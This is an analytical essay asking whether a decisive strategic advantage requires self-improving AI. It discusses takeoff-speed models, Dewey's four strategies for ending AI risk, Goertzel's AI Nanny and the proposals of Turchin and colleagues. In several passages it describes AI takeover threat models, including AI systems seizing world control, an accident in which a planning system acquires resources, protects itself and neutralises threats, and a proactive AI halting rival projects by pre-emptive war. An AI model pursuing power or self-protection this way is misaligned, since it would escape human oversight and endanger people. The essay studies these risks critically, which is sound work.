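# Whether decisive strategic advantage requires self-improving AI, or any AI at all

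## Decisive strategic advantage and self-improving AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient to enable the holder "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala, 2018, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*). Writers on AI usually associate the idea with a scenario in which an AI becomes good at designing AI, each improvement speeds up the next, and the AI or its owners soon far surpass every rival.

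The definition of decisive strategic advantage does not specify a technology or a speed. This leaves open whether an AI that does not improve itself, or a technology other than AI, could give someone the same advantage. The usual non-AI candidates are molecular manufacturing (proposed production of goods by machines that place molecules with atomic precision) and whole brain emulation (a proposed computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour). Daniel Dewey considered both possibilities in a 2015 paper on how to end the danger from fast-moving AI projects.

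### What counts as decisive

Having the strongest army in the world does not by itself give a state a decisive strategic advantage. Weaker states may still be able to deter conquest, as several have done for decades with nuclear weapons. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether a technology confers such an advantage depends on the holder's situation, since one that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. Domination may also require safety from later attacks, including those using weapons that rivals have not yet built, whereas military superiority concerns only current forces.

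Sotala points out that whoever is authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal could trigger a third world war without superhuman intelligence. That person could kill on an enormous scale and still have no way to rule what was left. For cases like this, Sotala coined a weaker term, major strategic advantage, which means enough advantage "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He counts a risk as catastrophic if it could badly harm people's welfare across the world and kill at least ten million of them.

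He had a practical reason for using the weaker term. Suppose two AI systems could each take over the world if they had long enough to prepare. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has reason to act early, even with a small chance of success. A failed attempt could still kill hundreds of millions of people. Evidence that an AI could cause mass harm is therefore evidence of a major advantage, but it does not prove a decisive one.

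An actor with a decisive strategic advantage might use it to form a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that mostly left people alone. States could also form a singleton by treaty without any of them having a decisive advantage, and an actor that had one could decline to use it.

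Bostrom distinguished having a decisive strategic advantage from deciding to use it. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, reports his view that a superintelligent AI would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage to form a singleton. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, combines the two by defining an actor as having a decisive advantage if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while its own development continues. By this definition, a pathogen that killed 99 per cent of humanity and spared a chosen few would give a decisive advantage to some terrorist groups but to no democracy. This test is easier to apply than "complete world domination", which is vague. But it seems better to consider whether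 a technology could confer the power separately from who would dare to use it.

The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could be a state, a company, a small group inside either, or an AI acting for itself. The method depends on the type of holder. As pimpale notes, a state can reveal some weapons and rely on the threat, whereas a company with a secret drone swarm has to keep it secret because the government would otherwise neutralise it. The holder must also be able to direct the advantage. Grace points out that all the copies of an AI program might together be more capable than the rest of humanity, yet the program could still lack any strategic advantage because thousands of different owners were running the copies for their own purposes.

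### Bostrom's argument from takeoff speed

Most of this literature builds on an idea the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed humans at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that accelerates until AI far surpasses human ability.

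Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. The economist Robin Hanson reports on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries, and that he thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. Later writers have shifted the labels, and pimpale counts months to years as slow. For most purposes it is enough to call days to months fast and years to decades slow, because the length of takeoff matters mainly in comparison with the gap in time between rival projects.

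In the historical cases Bostrom considered, the gap between the leading project and the runner-up ranged from a few months to a few years, according to Grace's summary. Suppose the runner-up is six months behind and takeoff lasts a week. The leader then finishes takeoff before the runner-up starts. For those six months, one project has a superintelligence and nobody else has anything close, which Bostrom thought would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. He also argued that if progress accelerates during takeoff, a closer rival that has already begun its own takeoff may still be far less capable when the leader finishes.

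How much more capable a lead makes one AI than its rival depends on how strongly capability feeds back into growth. Many models of self-improvement, as Ord explains, use the equation Ȧ = kAʳ, where A is the AI's capability, Ȧ is the rate at which it grows, and r sets the strength of that feedback. With r = 1, growth is exponential. If capability doubles every four months, a leader six months ahead stays about 2.8 times as capable as its rival for as long as the trend lasts. With r = 2, capability approaches a vertical asymptote, and the same six-month lead makes the leader 1.5 times as capable as its rival a year before the leader reaches the asymptote, 7 times a month before, and about 27 times a week before.

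Nobody has to believe in the asymptote, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field does. He shows that other equations, such as Ȧ = A log(A), give growth faster than exponential that never reaches one. The leader's multiple keeps widening there too. (Twenty-seven times the capability is of course not twenty-seven times the power, and the equations leave the exchange rate between them open.)

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wrote a dissenting note in Grace's post, thought the whole scenario unlikely. He argued that new technologies normally spread through the world, or at worst stay within one country or coalition in wartime. A small group with better technology would still do further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its technology were good enough to make up for its smaller size. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity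 to outcompete the rest of the world. A reader, diegocaleiro, objected that the team need not outproduce the world, since overpowering the world's armies might be enough. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments would be more likely to seize a rich firm's assets than to let it steal theirs.

Grace raised a narrower doubt in the comments. Early in a takeoff, most of the AI's improvement still comes from the outside world, which suggests that the outside world is improving about as fast as the AI.

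The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Christiano accepted that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. He doubted that such changes would come. In Bostrom's argument, self-improvement is therefore the reason to expect a jump in capability large enough to put one project decisively ahead of its rivals. Anyone who thinks a decisive advantage is possible without self-improvement has to identify another cause of such a jump, or explain how a lead could last and grow without one.

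### What "non-self-improving" can mean

An AI is non-self-improving if it does not gain its power by repeatedly improving AI systems. This definition covers at least five quite different situations.

The clearest case of AI that does not improve itself is a system whose parameters stay fixed after training. It may still read, take notes and use tools, but its skill a year after release will be roughly what it was at release. Even this case is not clear-cut. In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) count learning as one of four levels on which an AI can improve, along with hardware, code and goals, and divide these into around 30 sublevels. Returns shrink at each sublevel, but gains on different ones may multiply. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that an AI could reach a mild form of superintelligence without recursion. Thirty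 gains of 10 per cent each would come to a factor of about 17 if they multiplied. The weak point is whether they would multiply, which the paper models but does not measure.

Human researchers may instead build each successor, as they have for most of the field's history. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from this case, using a model by the economist Charles Jones. In the model, the rate of algorithmic improvement depends on the number of researchers and the current level of technology. The key quantity is an elasticity, the percentage change in the rate of improvement when the level of technology rises by 1 per cent and the number of researchers stays constant. If the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors it is well below 1, so steady growth takes ever more researchers.

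Then there is AI that assists AI research without setting off a self-sustaining loop. This is the hardest case to place and, in 2026, the most important. Cunningham and colleagues add AI capability to the Jones model as a second channel: better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Progress accelerates without any growth in researchers or computing power when

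direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on the rate of improvement) > 1,

with every effect expressed as an elasticity. To invent some numbers, a direct effect of 0.5 and a product of 0.3 give 0.8. The AI is helping, perhaps a lot, and the acceleration still fizzles out. Raise the product to 0.6 and the total is 1.1, and progress feeds itself.

Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong. Cunningham and colleagues make the point in general terms, and Ord's version of the model shows it for research in which AI does all the work. In that case, the exponent r in the growth equation becomes 1 + λ − β. Here λ measures the gain from adding researchers, who partly duplicate each other's efforts, and β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If β is larger than λ, r falls below 1, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of computers could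 automate every job in AI research and still see its growth rate decline.

An AI that could improve itself might also choose not to. One reason Turchin and Denkenberger give is the time testing takes. Confirming that a new version of a chess program is 1 per cent better than the old one takes more than 10,000 games, or about a day on a home computer, and a more complex system has many more ways to fail. An AI racing a rival that spends no time on upgrades might settle for a small, predictable amount of self-improvement before pursuing its plans, and it would be dangerous because of what it could already do.

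Lastly, an AI system can supply more labour without improving itself if more copies of it are run. Ord writes the total labour that AI supplies as L = CA, where C is the computing power devoted to it and A is the efficiency with which the AI uses that power. If C doubles while A stays fixed, the same system supplies twice as much labour. If the copies also earn money that buys more computers, this creates a feedback loop, and Cunningham and colleagues include one of this kind in their extended models. The loop depends on factories and power stations, so it is presumably slower than one that runs through software alone.

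In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), K. Eric Drexler described a borderline case of self-improving AI. He argued that AI would advance through the automation of research and development. Many specialised systems would each perform some task of AI research, and together they would produce better specialised systems. The technology would improve recursively and quickly, with people setting the goals. No single agent would rewrite its own code, and Drexler thought such agents had no natural role in the process.

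A world like Drexler's belongs with recursive self-improvement here because its development process improves itself, even though it lacks the self-modifying machine most people picture. Bostrom's argument depends on how fast the leader's technology moves, not on which program edits which. But such a world would change who holds the result. The services would be spread over many firms and customers, so Grace's point about copies with different owners applies.

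### Routes to an advantage

An actor could gain power by using AI directly to break into computers, manipulate people, plan campaigns or run a large share of the economy. Sotala calls the relevant skills crucial capabilities, and his examples are biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. An AI with only those skills might be dangerous even if it were mediocre at everything else. An intelligence explosion is one of six entries in his overview of where an AI's power could come from. Another is a gradual shift of power, which Sotala (2016) had already described in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*. In that scenario, AI systems make up a growing part of the economy, which strengthens the incentive to give them still more control, and no one has to seize power by force at any stage.

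AI could instead invent a technology that confers the advantage. pimpale expects the first dangerous inventions to be technologies that people already foresee and that would have arrived within 20 to 50 years anyway, since those are easier to reach than unimagined ones. An actor who feared being overtaken would also have reason to use the first one that worked. But a weapon has to be physically built. Critics whose objections pimpale collects point out that this may take energy, physical experiments and time, however clever the designer, and that a novel weapon may fail when its owners try to use it.

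People could also invent the decisive technology without AI. Bostrom raised this possibility in 2005, before the term "decisive strategic advantage" existed. He wrote that a singleton was a plausible outcome if a single agency obtained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in "artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology" and could then keep others from catching up. Whole brain emulation is harder to classify. The emulated mind runs on a computer, but people copy it from a brain rather than design it. A large population of fast emulations could also do whatever a large population of AI researchers could, including AI research.

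These routes differ in the AI capabilities they require. To use AI directly, an actor needs a system that is strong in a few fields relevant to conflict. To invent with AI, it needs a system that is good at research, and many copies of a fixed system might be good enough. A project that invents without AI has to get its lead from human researchers working at human speed, and Christiano's remark about small groups applies fully to it.

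### Where present systems stand

AI systems already help to build their successors. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a measure of how much they help, using a scale of automation levels from the research institute Epoch AI. At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5 it works with no person involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5.

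All of these figures are self-reported and, in a sense, self-rated. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the procedure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026, including messages between staff, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then examined how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked the ratings. The rise since February is steep enough that moderate errors would not erase it, but the exact figure of 26% deserves little weight.

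The share of tasks that Claude does also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in a risk assessment published in August, said AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. This too is the company's own judgement, and it is compatible with the 26 per cent. If Claude finished its 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. In practice, people also work faster on the tasks they share with Claude, which raises the figure, while the work that only humans do limits it. According to The Decoder, human review of code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

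Benchmarks do not settle the matter either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. The success rate rose from roughly 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But Anthropic concedes in the same piece that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

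Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at the evaluation organisation METR, tried to estimate directly whether the self-improvement loop sustains itself. They calculated that it would if each one-point rise in Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Using reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimated that the actual gain has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, which is below the threshold. They describe this as a back-of-the-envelope figure with vast uncertainty in both the data and the model, and part of their paper lists what they would like AI companies to disclose, including the share of technical advances that AI produces. They also find that the gain per point has been increasing recently, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

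Whether recursive self-improvement has already begun depends partly on how the term is defined. Ord's definition is broad enough to include cases where humans still do almost all the work, so by his definition it began some time ago. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic reserves the term for a model that builds its successor fully autonomously, which has not happened yet. The threshold that Cunningham and colleagues estimate is more useful for Bostrom's argument than either definition, because it concerns whether progress accelerates by itself. By their estimates, the leading laboratories in 2026 use AI to assist research but do not have a self-sustaining loop.

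That condition might be enough to matter for a long time. Anthropic has sketched a future in which people keep control of the direction of research and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself on this path. That would be a multiple of 100 to 1,000 without an intelligence explosion. Christiano required a multiple of 10,000, but he was thinking of a team with a billion dollars, and a firm or government that starts out larger needs a smaller one.

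## Dewey's four ways to end the danger from AI projects

Daniel Dewey's *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (2015) reviews ways to stop the world from repeatedly running the same risk, including a decisive technological lead. Dewey imagined a future in which every AI development project carries some existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects) from fast takeoff. He argued that humanity's chances of survival decay exponentially as long as such projects continue. The risk period lasts until something ends that decay.

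### The decay argument

If each project has an independent probability p of ending in catastrophe, the chance of surviving n projects is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a risk of 1 per cent per project, the chance of survival is about 50 per cent after 69 projects, 37 per cent after 100, and below 1 per cent after 500. If the risk per project is halved, the chance of survival falls to 50 per cent after 138 projects instead of 69. Making each project somewhat safer therefore only delays the point at which catastrophe becomes likely, and Dewey wanted a way to end the risk period altogether.

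Dewey (2014) made a similar argument in a talk, *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, but counted uses of AI instead of projects. He described an accident in which people misuse a system with very powerful planning abilities. In pursuing its task, the system acquires resources, protects itself and neutralises threats, with side effects on a global scale. Any single use might go well, but an accident becomes likely over many uses. He judged that planning and enacting a complete solution was probably too hard, because too much about future AI was unknown. He preferred incremental work that would leave later generations better informed, coordinated and equipped. The 2015 paper is best read in the same spirit, as a survey of what might work.

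The formula depends on the number of projects, so the danger builds up faster when more people run them. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) estimate that the number of AI teams is within an order of magnitude of 100 and that around ten large companies do most of the research. The chance of survival would be 90 per cent if ten companies each ran one project with a 1 per cent risk, and 37 per cent if 100 teams did.

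### Whether the risk stays the same

The simplest assumption is that every project carries the same known risk, independent of the others. It is also the least favourable to long-run survival, unless risk rises over time. The table compares it with three alternatives. In all four cases, the first project has an average risk of 1 per cent.

| Risk per project | Survival after 10 projects | After 100 | After 500 |
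|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| Either 0% or 2% for every project, with even odds | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| The same for every project, equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 2% | 91% | 43% | 10% |
| 1% at first, then 5% lower with each project | 92% | 82% | 82% |

Suppose nobody knows whether AI projects are dangerous, and there is an even chance that all of them are safe or that each carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe. The overall chance of survival then never falls below 50 per cent, however many projects there are, because there is a 50 per cent chance that they are all safe. People who had survived 100 projects would have grounds to put about 88 per cent on that possibility. But if each project does carry a 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 100 of them is only 13 per cent.

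The floor depends on a real possibility that the risk is zero or negligible. If the risk could be anywhere between 0 and 2 per cent, the probability of survival still falls towards zero, though much more slowly than Dewey's exponential.

Learning improves the odds of survival more. If each project taught its successors enough to cut the remaining risk by a twentieth, the chance of survival would level off at around 82 per cent. More generally, the long-run odds stay above zero as long as the risks of all future projects add up to a finite total, so the risk has to shrink fast enough but need never reach zero. The risk period would then in effect end by itself, without a treaty or anyone gaining an advantage over others.

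It is hard to say whether people would learn. Leicht points out in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy* that the growth of nuclear power in the United States stalled after the accident at Three Mile Island, and that the Soviet Union became warier after Chernobyl. Both countries badly wanted the technology and still slowed down, but they could survive those accidents. In a fast takeoff, people may not survive the first serious accident, so they would have to learn from near misses.

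Risk could also rise, as Turchin and colleagues say it did with nuclear weapons. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, wrote a report on whether a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Later programmes took less care. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb over its own troops, and Indian scientists dropped explosives for their country's first bomb while assembling it. These few anecdotes do not establish a trend, but they count against assuming that later projects will be safer.

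After ten projects, the four assumptions in the table give almost the same odds, so people could learn very little from a short run without disaster about which of them was true. Dewey's argument is conditional on each project carrying some risk, and the part of that condition most open to doubt is that the risk persists.

The assumption about risk affects which projects an actor might feel entitled to attempt. Suppose that one drastic project would either destroy the world or end the risk period for good, and that the alternative is 100 ordinary projects. If each ordinary project carries a constant risk of 1 per cent, the drastic project improves the odds of survival as long as its chance of catastrophe is below about 63 per cent. That threshold falls to 43 per cent if the risk per project is equally likely to be 0 or 2 per cent, and to 18 per cent under the learning assumption. An actor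 who relies too heavily on the constant-risk formula could therefore accept a drastic project that lowers the odds of survival.

### Three constraints

Dewey thought that governments might nationalise, regulate or restrict AI projects, and that an effective strategy would have to work even if they did. He also counted governments as a resource, because they would have reasons and means to reduce the risk from fast takeoff.

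A strategy must also allow for the control problem, the problem of getting a highly capable AI to act as its makers intend. A careful project has to solve some form of this problem as well as build the AI, so there is no reason to expect it to finish before a careless rival that only builds the AI.

Dewey's remaining constraint is that many projects will be unable or unwilling to pay for a robust solution, even if one exists. If every project carries a 1 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 100 projects is 37 per cent. Making 90 of every 100 perfectly safe raises that chance to 90 per cent, but it still falls to 50 per cent after about 690 projects. If the other ten are reckless and carry a 5 per cent risk each, the chance of surviving the first 100 projects is only 60 per cent.

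Turchin and colleagues focus their paper on this last difficulty. They call a safety measure local if it affects one AI and global if it affects every AI that anyone might build. Giving a system good goals or confining it is a local measure, as are most published proposals. Even a perfect local solution doesn't end the risk period unless everyone adopts it or someone can impose it.

### The four strategies

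Dewey found four classes of strategy that could plausibly end the risk period.

**International coordination** relies on the power of governments, which could agree to ban dangerous projects, restrict them or run them jointly. Turchin and colleagues compare a joint AI laboratory to the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put nuclear research under international control, and cite Dewey for the precedent. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recently made a similar proposal, "Plan A". According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, it would replace a race to superintelligence with roughly a decade of slower, transparent development. In the decay model, this would mean fewer projects and perhaps safer ones. The slowdown would end the risk period only if the extra time produced methods of control that everyone then used, or if the agreement never lapsed.

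A **sovereign AI** is a superintelligent AI that acts independently on a global scale. It would prevent dangerous takeoffs elsewhere. Of the four strategies, this one requires the most reliable control, because no human institution would be strong enough to correct the AI afterwards.

In an **AI-empowered project**, people still make the decisions, and AI supplies the capabilities. A company, government or coalition would use its AI system to gain enough power to stop or supervise everyone else's systems.

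In Dewey's last class, **other decisive technological advantage**, an actor gets similar power from a technology other than AI, such as molecular manufacturing. The word "other" suggests that Dewey also regarded the AI-based strategies as decisive technological advantages, with AI as one of several possible sources.

Nate Soares, the new executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, said in an online Q&A in June 2015 that he could see only two paths, compared with Dewey's four. Either someone builds an aligned AI powerful enough to prevent dangerous systems from undergoing intelligence explosions, or there is a very large amount of global coordination. He did not list decisive technology other than AI as a separate path, and he mentioned whole brain emulation only as something the world might reach under coordination. He defined the first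 path by what the AI must be able to do, and did not say that it must have improved itself to gain that ability.

### What the last two strategies imply

Two of the four ways, the AI-empowered project and the other decisive technological advantage, bear on whether a decisive strategic advantage requires self-improving AI. Turchin and colleagues report that Dewey thought a non-self-improving AI could provide the advantage, and that he listed non-AI technology as another option. The reasoning behind this can be reconstructed in six premises, though the numbering and wording are not Dewey's.

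1. The risk period ends when someone lastingly prevents dangerous AI projects or makes them harmless.
2. An actor far enough ahead of everyone else in technology could do this without their agreement.
3. Whether the actor could do it depends on how far ahead it is, and not on how it got there.
4. People using an AI that has not improved itself could get far enough ahead.
5. People using a technology other than AI could get far enough ahead.
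6. Being far enough ahead to end the risk period without others' agreement amounts to a decisive strategic advantage.

Premises 4 and 6 imply that a decisive strategic advantage does not require self-improving AI, and premises 5 and 6 imply that it does not require AI at all. The first three premises explain why this matters to anyone dealing with fast takeoff.

Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, since Bostrom's account of decisive strategic advantage mentions no particular source. The argument depends mostly on premises 4 and 5, and Dewey's four strategies do not establish either of them. For instance, a project whose owners command an obedient AI that has improved itself a thousandfold would fit Dewey's category of AI-empowered projects, but it would not support premise 4. That premise needs evidence about what a fixed system could do for its owners, and premise 5 needs evidence about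 particular technologies.

Someone with Dewey's aim still has good reason to look for a route without self-improvement, because a group that sets off an intelligence explosion to end the danger from fast takeoff is running another project that poses that danger. Turchin and colleagues make the same point when they describe using the first human-level AI to gain power over the world without the "dangerous and unpredictable route of recursive self-improvement". A non-AI technology would also avoid takeoff risk, though it might well bring its own dangers.

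Dewey's list doesn't show that a decisive advantage is likely, because he started from a goal and asked what would achieve it. A list of ways to pay off a debt can correctly include winning the lottery, however unlikely a win is. Similarly, one can accept that a decisive non-AI technology would end the risk period and still think that nobody will ever have one, or that it would arrive long after the AI projects it was supposed to stop. Bostrom's argument from takeoff speed was a forecast, and Dewey's four strategies do not replace it with another.

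### Whether stopping other projects takes world domination

Premise 6 is also open to challenge. To end the risk period by force, an actor has to find dangerous projects, shut them down, and keep doing so for as long as anyone might start another. That takes a great deal of power, but not obviously complete world domination, which would also include control over taxes, borders and everything else a ruler might care about.

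One way to do it with less is to control something every project needs. Turchin and colleagues list supercomputers, programmers, knowledge, chip factories, internet access and electricity as possible choke points. They thought chip factories were the scarcest, with around 200 in the world when they wrote. An actor that controlled the factories could slow all future projects without disrupting the rest of human life. But existing computers might already be enough to build a dangerous AI, and Turchin and colleagues thought that enforcing any such restriction would take a global authority.

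Dewey's distinction between proactive and reactive approaches, as Turchin and colleagues report it, suggests another way to end the danger with less power. A proactive AI prevents others from creating AI, if necessary by pre-emptive war, while a reactive AI lets them go ahead and only limits their takeoffs or ensures that these are safe. A reactive AI would have to be fast, present everywhere and stronger than any AI that had just begun to take off, but it might never have to defeat an army.

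The power needed to stop an AI project depends on who is resisting. A government can close down a company within its borders today. A coalition of strong states can sanction or invade a weak one, as Turchin and colleagues note in comparing an AI agency with the enforcement of nuclear rules. To stop a nuclear-armed great power against its will, an actor would have to disarm it, make its retaliation ineffective or find some form of pressure that its weapons could not deter. Anyone who could do that to every great power would be close to dominating the world.

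Premise 6 is therefore plausible in the hard case and false in the easier ones. If all the great powers wanted dangerous projects stopped, a modest advantage over everyone else would be enough to stop them, and success would depend as much on coordination as on technology. Evidence that a technology could end the risk period is therefore not necessarily evidence that it could let its owner take over the world.

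Even complete military superiority might not end the danger from AI projects. A small team with ordinary computers is much harder to find than an army, and such teams would become more dangerous as the computing power needed for a dangerous project fell. An actor with a decisive weapon would still need surveillance to find them.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already proposed a system that would do all of this. It would be an AI somewhat more intelligent than humans, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a very large force of robots. It would keep dangerous technology in check while people worked out how to create a better kind of superintelligence. Its built-in goals would include strong inhibitions against rapidly changing its own intelligence, changing its goals, and doing anything that a strong majority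 of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number that Goertzel admitted was arbitrary.

He argued for it from five premises:

1. Halting the advance of technology is impracticable.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
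3. People will be less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and head off disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is much easier to build than a superintelligence that would very probably turn out well.
5. A permanent or very long ban on new technology is undesirable.

The first three give a reason to expect Dewey's risk period to get worse over time. The last is a value judgement, as Goertzel says, and it explains why the Nanny has to be temporary. He left more room for a permanent arrangement in a journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), which discussed a Nanny that would prevent superintelligence forever as well as one that would only delay it.

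Critics focused on the fourth premise. According to the LessWrong reference entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of programming a safe superintelligence. Goertzel found this kind of objection implausible. He saw keeping goals stable through radical self-modification as a deep philosophical and technical problem, whereas the Nanny would be a very large engineering project. He conceded that the difficulty depended on the design. A system built around explicit goals should, he thought, be fairly easy to turn into a Nanny, but a close copy of the brain would be much harder because its designers would have only a weak understanding of how it represented things. Today's leading systems are trained neural networks, which are closer to the brain copy in this respect.

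The Nanny's intended level of intelligence is also a problem. Goertzel called it only mildly superhuman, yet he suggested that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. Turchin and colleagues use the same comparison for the strongest of their four versions, which they class as a superintelligence with exactly the same control problems as any other. Limiting self-improvement does not make a system easy to control if it is already that powerful when its makers switch it on.

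Some proposed versions of Goertzel's Nanny AI are weaker than his. The simplest is a distributed surveillance system with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. The next is a large AI that relies on stored knowledge, built as an international project like the particle physics laboratory CERN. Another is a network of narrow AIs that serves as a police force. These are better examples of non-self-improving AI than Goertzel's own version, which is free to improve itself slowly.

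Someone has to put any version of the Nanny in charge. When critics told Goertzel that this would require a world government, he partly agreed. He said that either one party would install it without asking the others, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now. The first option assumes that the party already has something like a decisive advantage, or that the Nanny can win one for it. Goertzel lists the surveillance network and the robots among the Nanny's features, but he does not explain how one party would acquire them while others watched.

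Once installed, the Nanny would keep its lead by holding others back, whereas the leader in Bostrom's scenario stays ahead by accelerating. Goertzel replied to the worry that somebody might build a more intelligent machine by saying that the Nanny would notice in time, like an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees.

### What Turchin, Denkenberger and Green made of the scheme

Turchin and colleagues cite Dewey's four strategies but sort global solutions by how many advanced AIs are created. A ban or some other obstacle may prevent any from being created, one AI may prevent all others, many AIs may keep each other in check, or people may become part of the AI systems themselves. Dewey's two AI-based strategies belong with the single dominant AI, and international coordination could lead either to a ban or to one jointly built system.

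The solution of creating many AIs has no clear counterpart among Dewey's four. Its supporters hope that a network of AIs would together be more intelligent than any rogue system and could stop it from growing, much as an immune system stops a cancerous cell. If that worked, the risk period would end without a dominant actor, and premise 2 above would matter much less. Turchin and colleagues point out that a single AI might still kill everyone through a local action, such as building a very large bomb or releasing a virus, before the others could react.

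A short section of their paper considers an AI that does not improve itself. They credit Sotala with the idea that such an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage by designing weapons or by planning military and political strategy, and they add a few ways this might happen. The AI could be a human upload (a whole brain emulation) that gains power by running on fast hardware and becomes what they call an "AI king". It could belong to a superpower that is already close to world domination, and would then need to add only what the state's money, secrets and nuclear weapons did not already provide. They suggest that even a narrow AI that calculated nuclear war scenarios might be enough if it found a way to strike with a high probability of no retaliation. Turchin had worked out a plan based on narrow AI the year before.

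The superpower case is the most useful addition to Dewey's scheme because it considers how close an AI's owner already is to world domination, as well as what the AI could do alone. On this view, the same fixed system could be decisive for the United States or China but merely profitable for anyone else. But Turchin and colleagues offer no argument for their claim that these two countries are close to world domination, and each still faces the other's nuclear weapons. The paper also doesn't estimate how much an AI would have to add.

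It is also not quite consistent about where the advantage could come from. When discussing the AI Nanny, Turchin and colleagues say that a world government might appear if one country gained an overwhelming military advantage by means other than AI, such as nanotechnological weapons or narrow-AI robotics. Their reason is that if the advantage came from AI, AI safety would already be solved. That does not follow, because a country might gain its advantage with a limited system that was safe enough for the purpose and still not know how to control a superintelligence. Their own section on non-self-improving AI describes this possibility.

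Their more serious worry is how others would react on finding out. Other countries could regard an AI shutting down their projects as an act of war, and rivals who saw it coming might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Turchin and colleagues cite the strategist Herman Kahn's remark that building a doomsday bomb could be more provocative than a nuclear attack, and they add that even the intention to build a dominating AI could draw the attention of foreign and domestic secret services. Treating AI as a means of conquest also gives every state a motive to militarise its own.

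Dewey's constraint about governments is also an objection to two of his strategies for ending the risk period, an AI-empowered project and a decisive non-AI technology. A known attempt at either could speed up rival projects and make them more careless, which would raise both n and p in the decay formula. If the attempt then failed, the world would be worse off than if nobody had tried. Secrecy would avoid provoking rivals, but it becomes harder to maintain as the project grows.

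Near ties would also be a problem, because a plan in which the first AI prevents all the others requires one that is clearly first. Turchin and colleagues note that two people filed the first telephone patent applications within three hours of each other in 1876, and they thought there were already enough AI teams in 2019 for several fast takeoffs to happen at once.

In the end they preferred approaches that could spread without conquest, including Drexler's specialised AI services, safety methods sold to other developers, and cheap, limited AI systems that would reduce demand for dangerous ones. They did not recommend that anyone seek a decisive advantage with a non-self-improving AI, and they judged that the world lacked both the coordination to build an AI Nanny and the technology to upload a human.

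## How an AI that does not improve itself could gain an advantage

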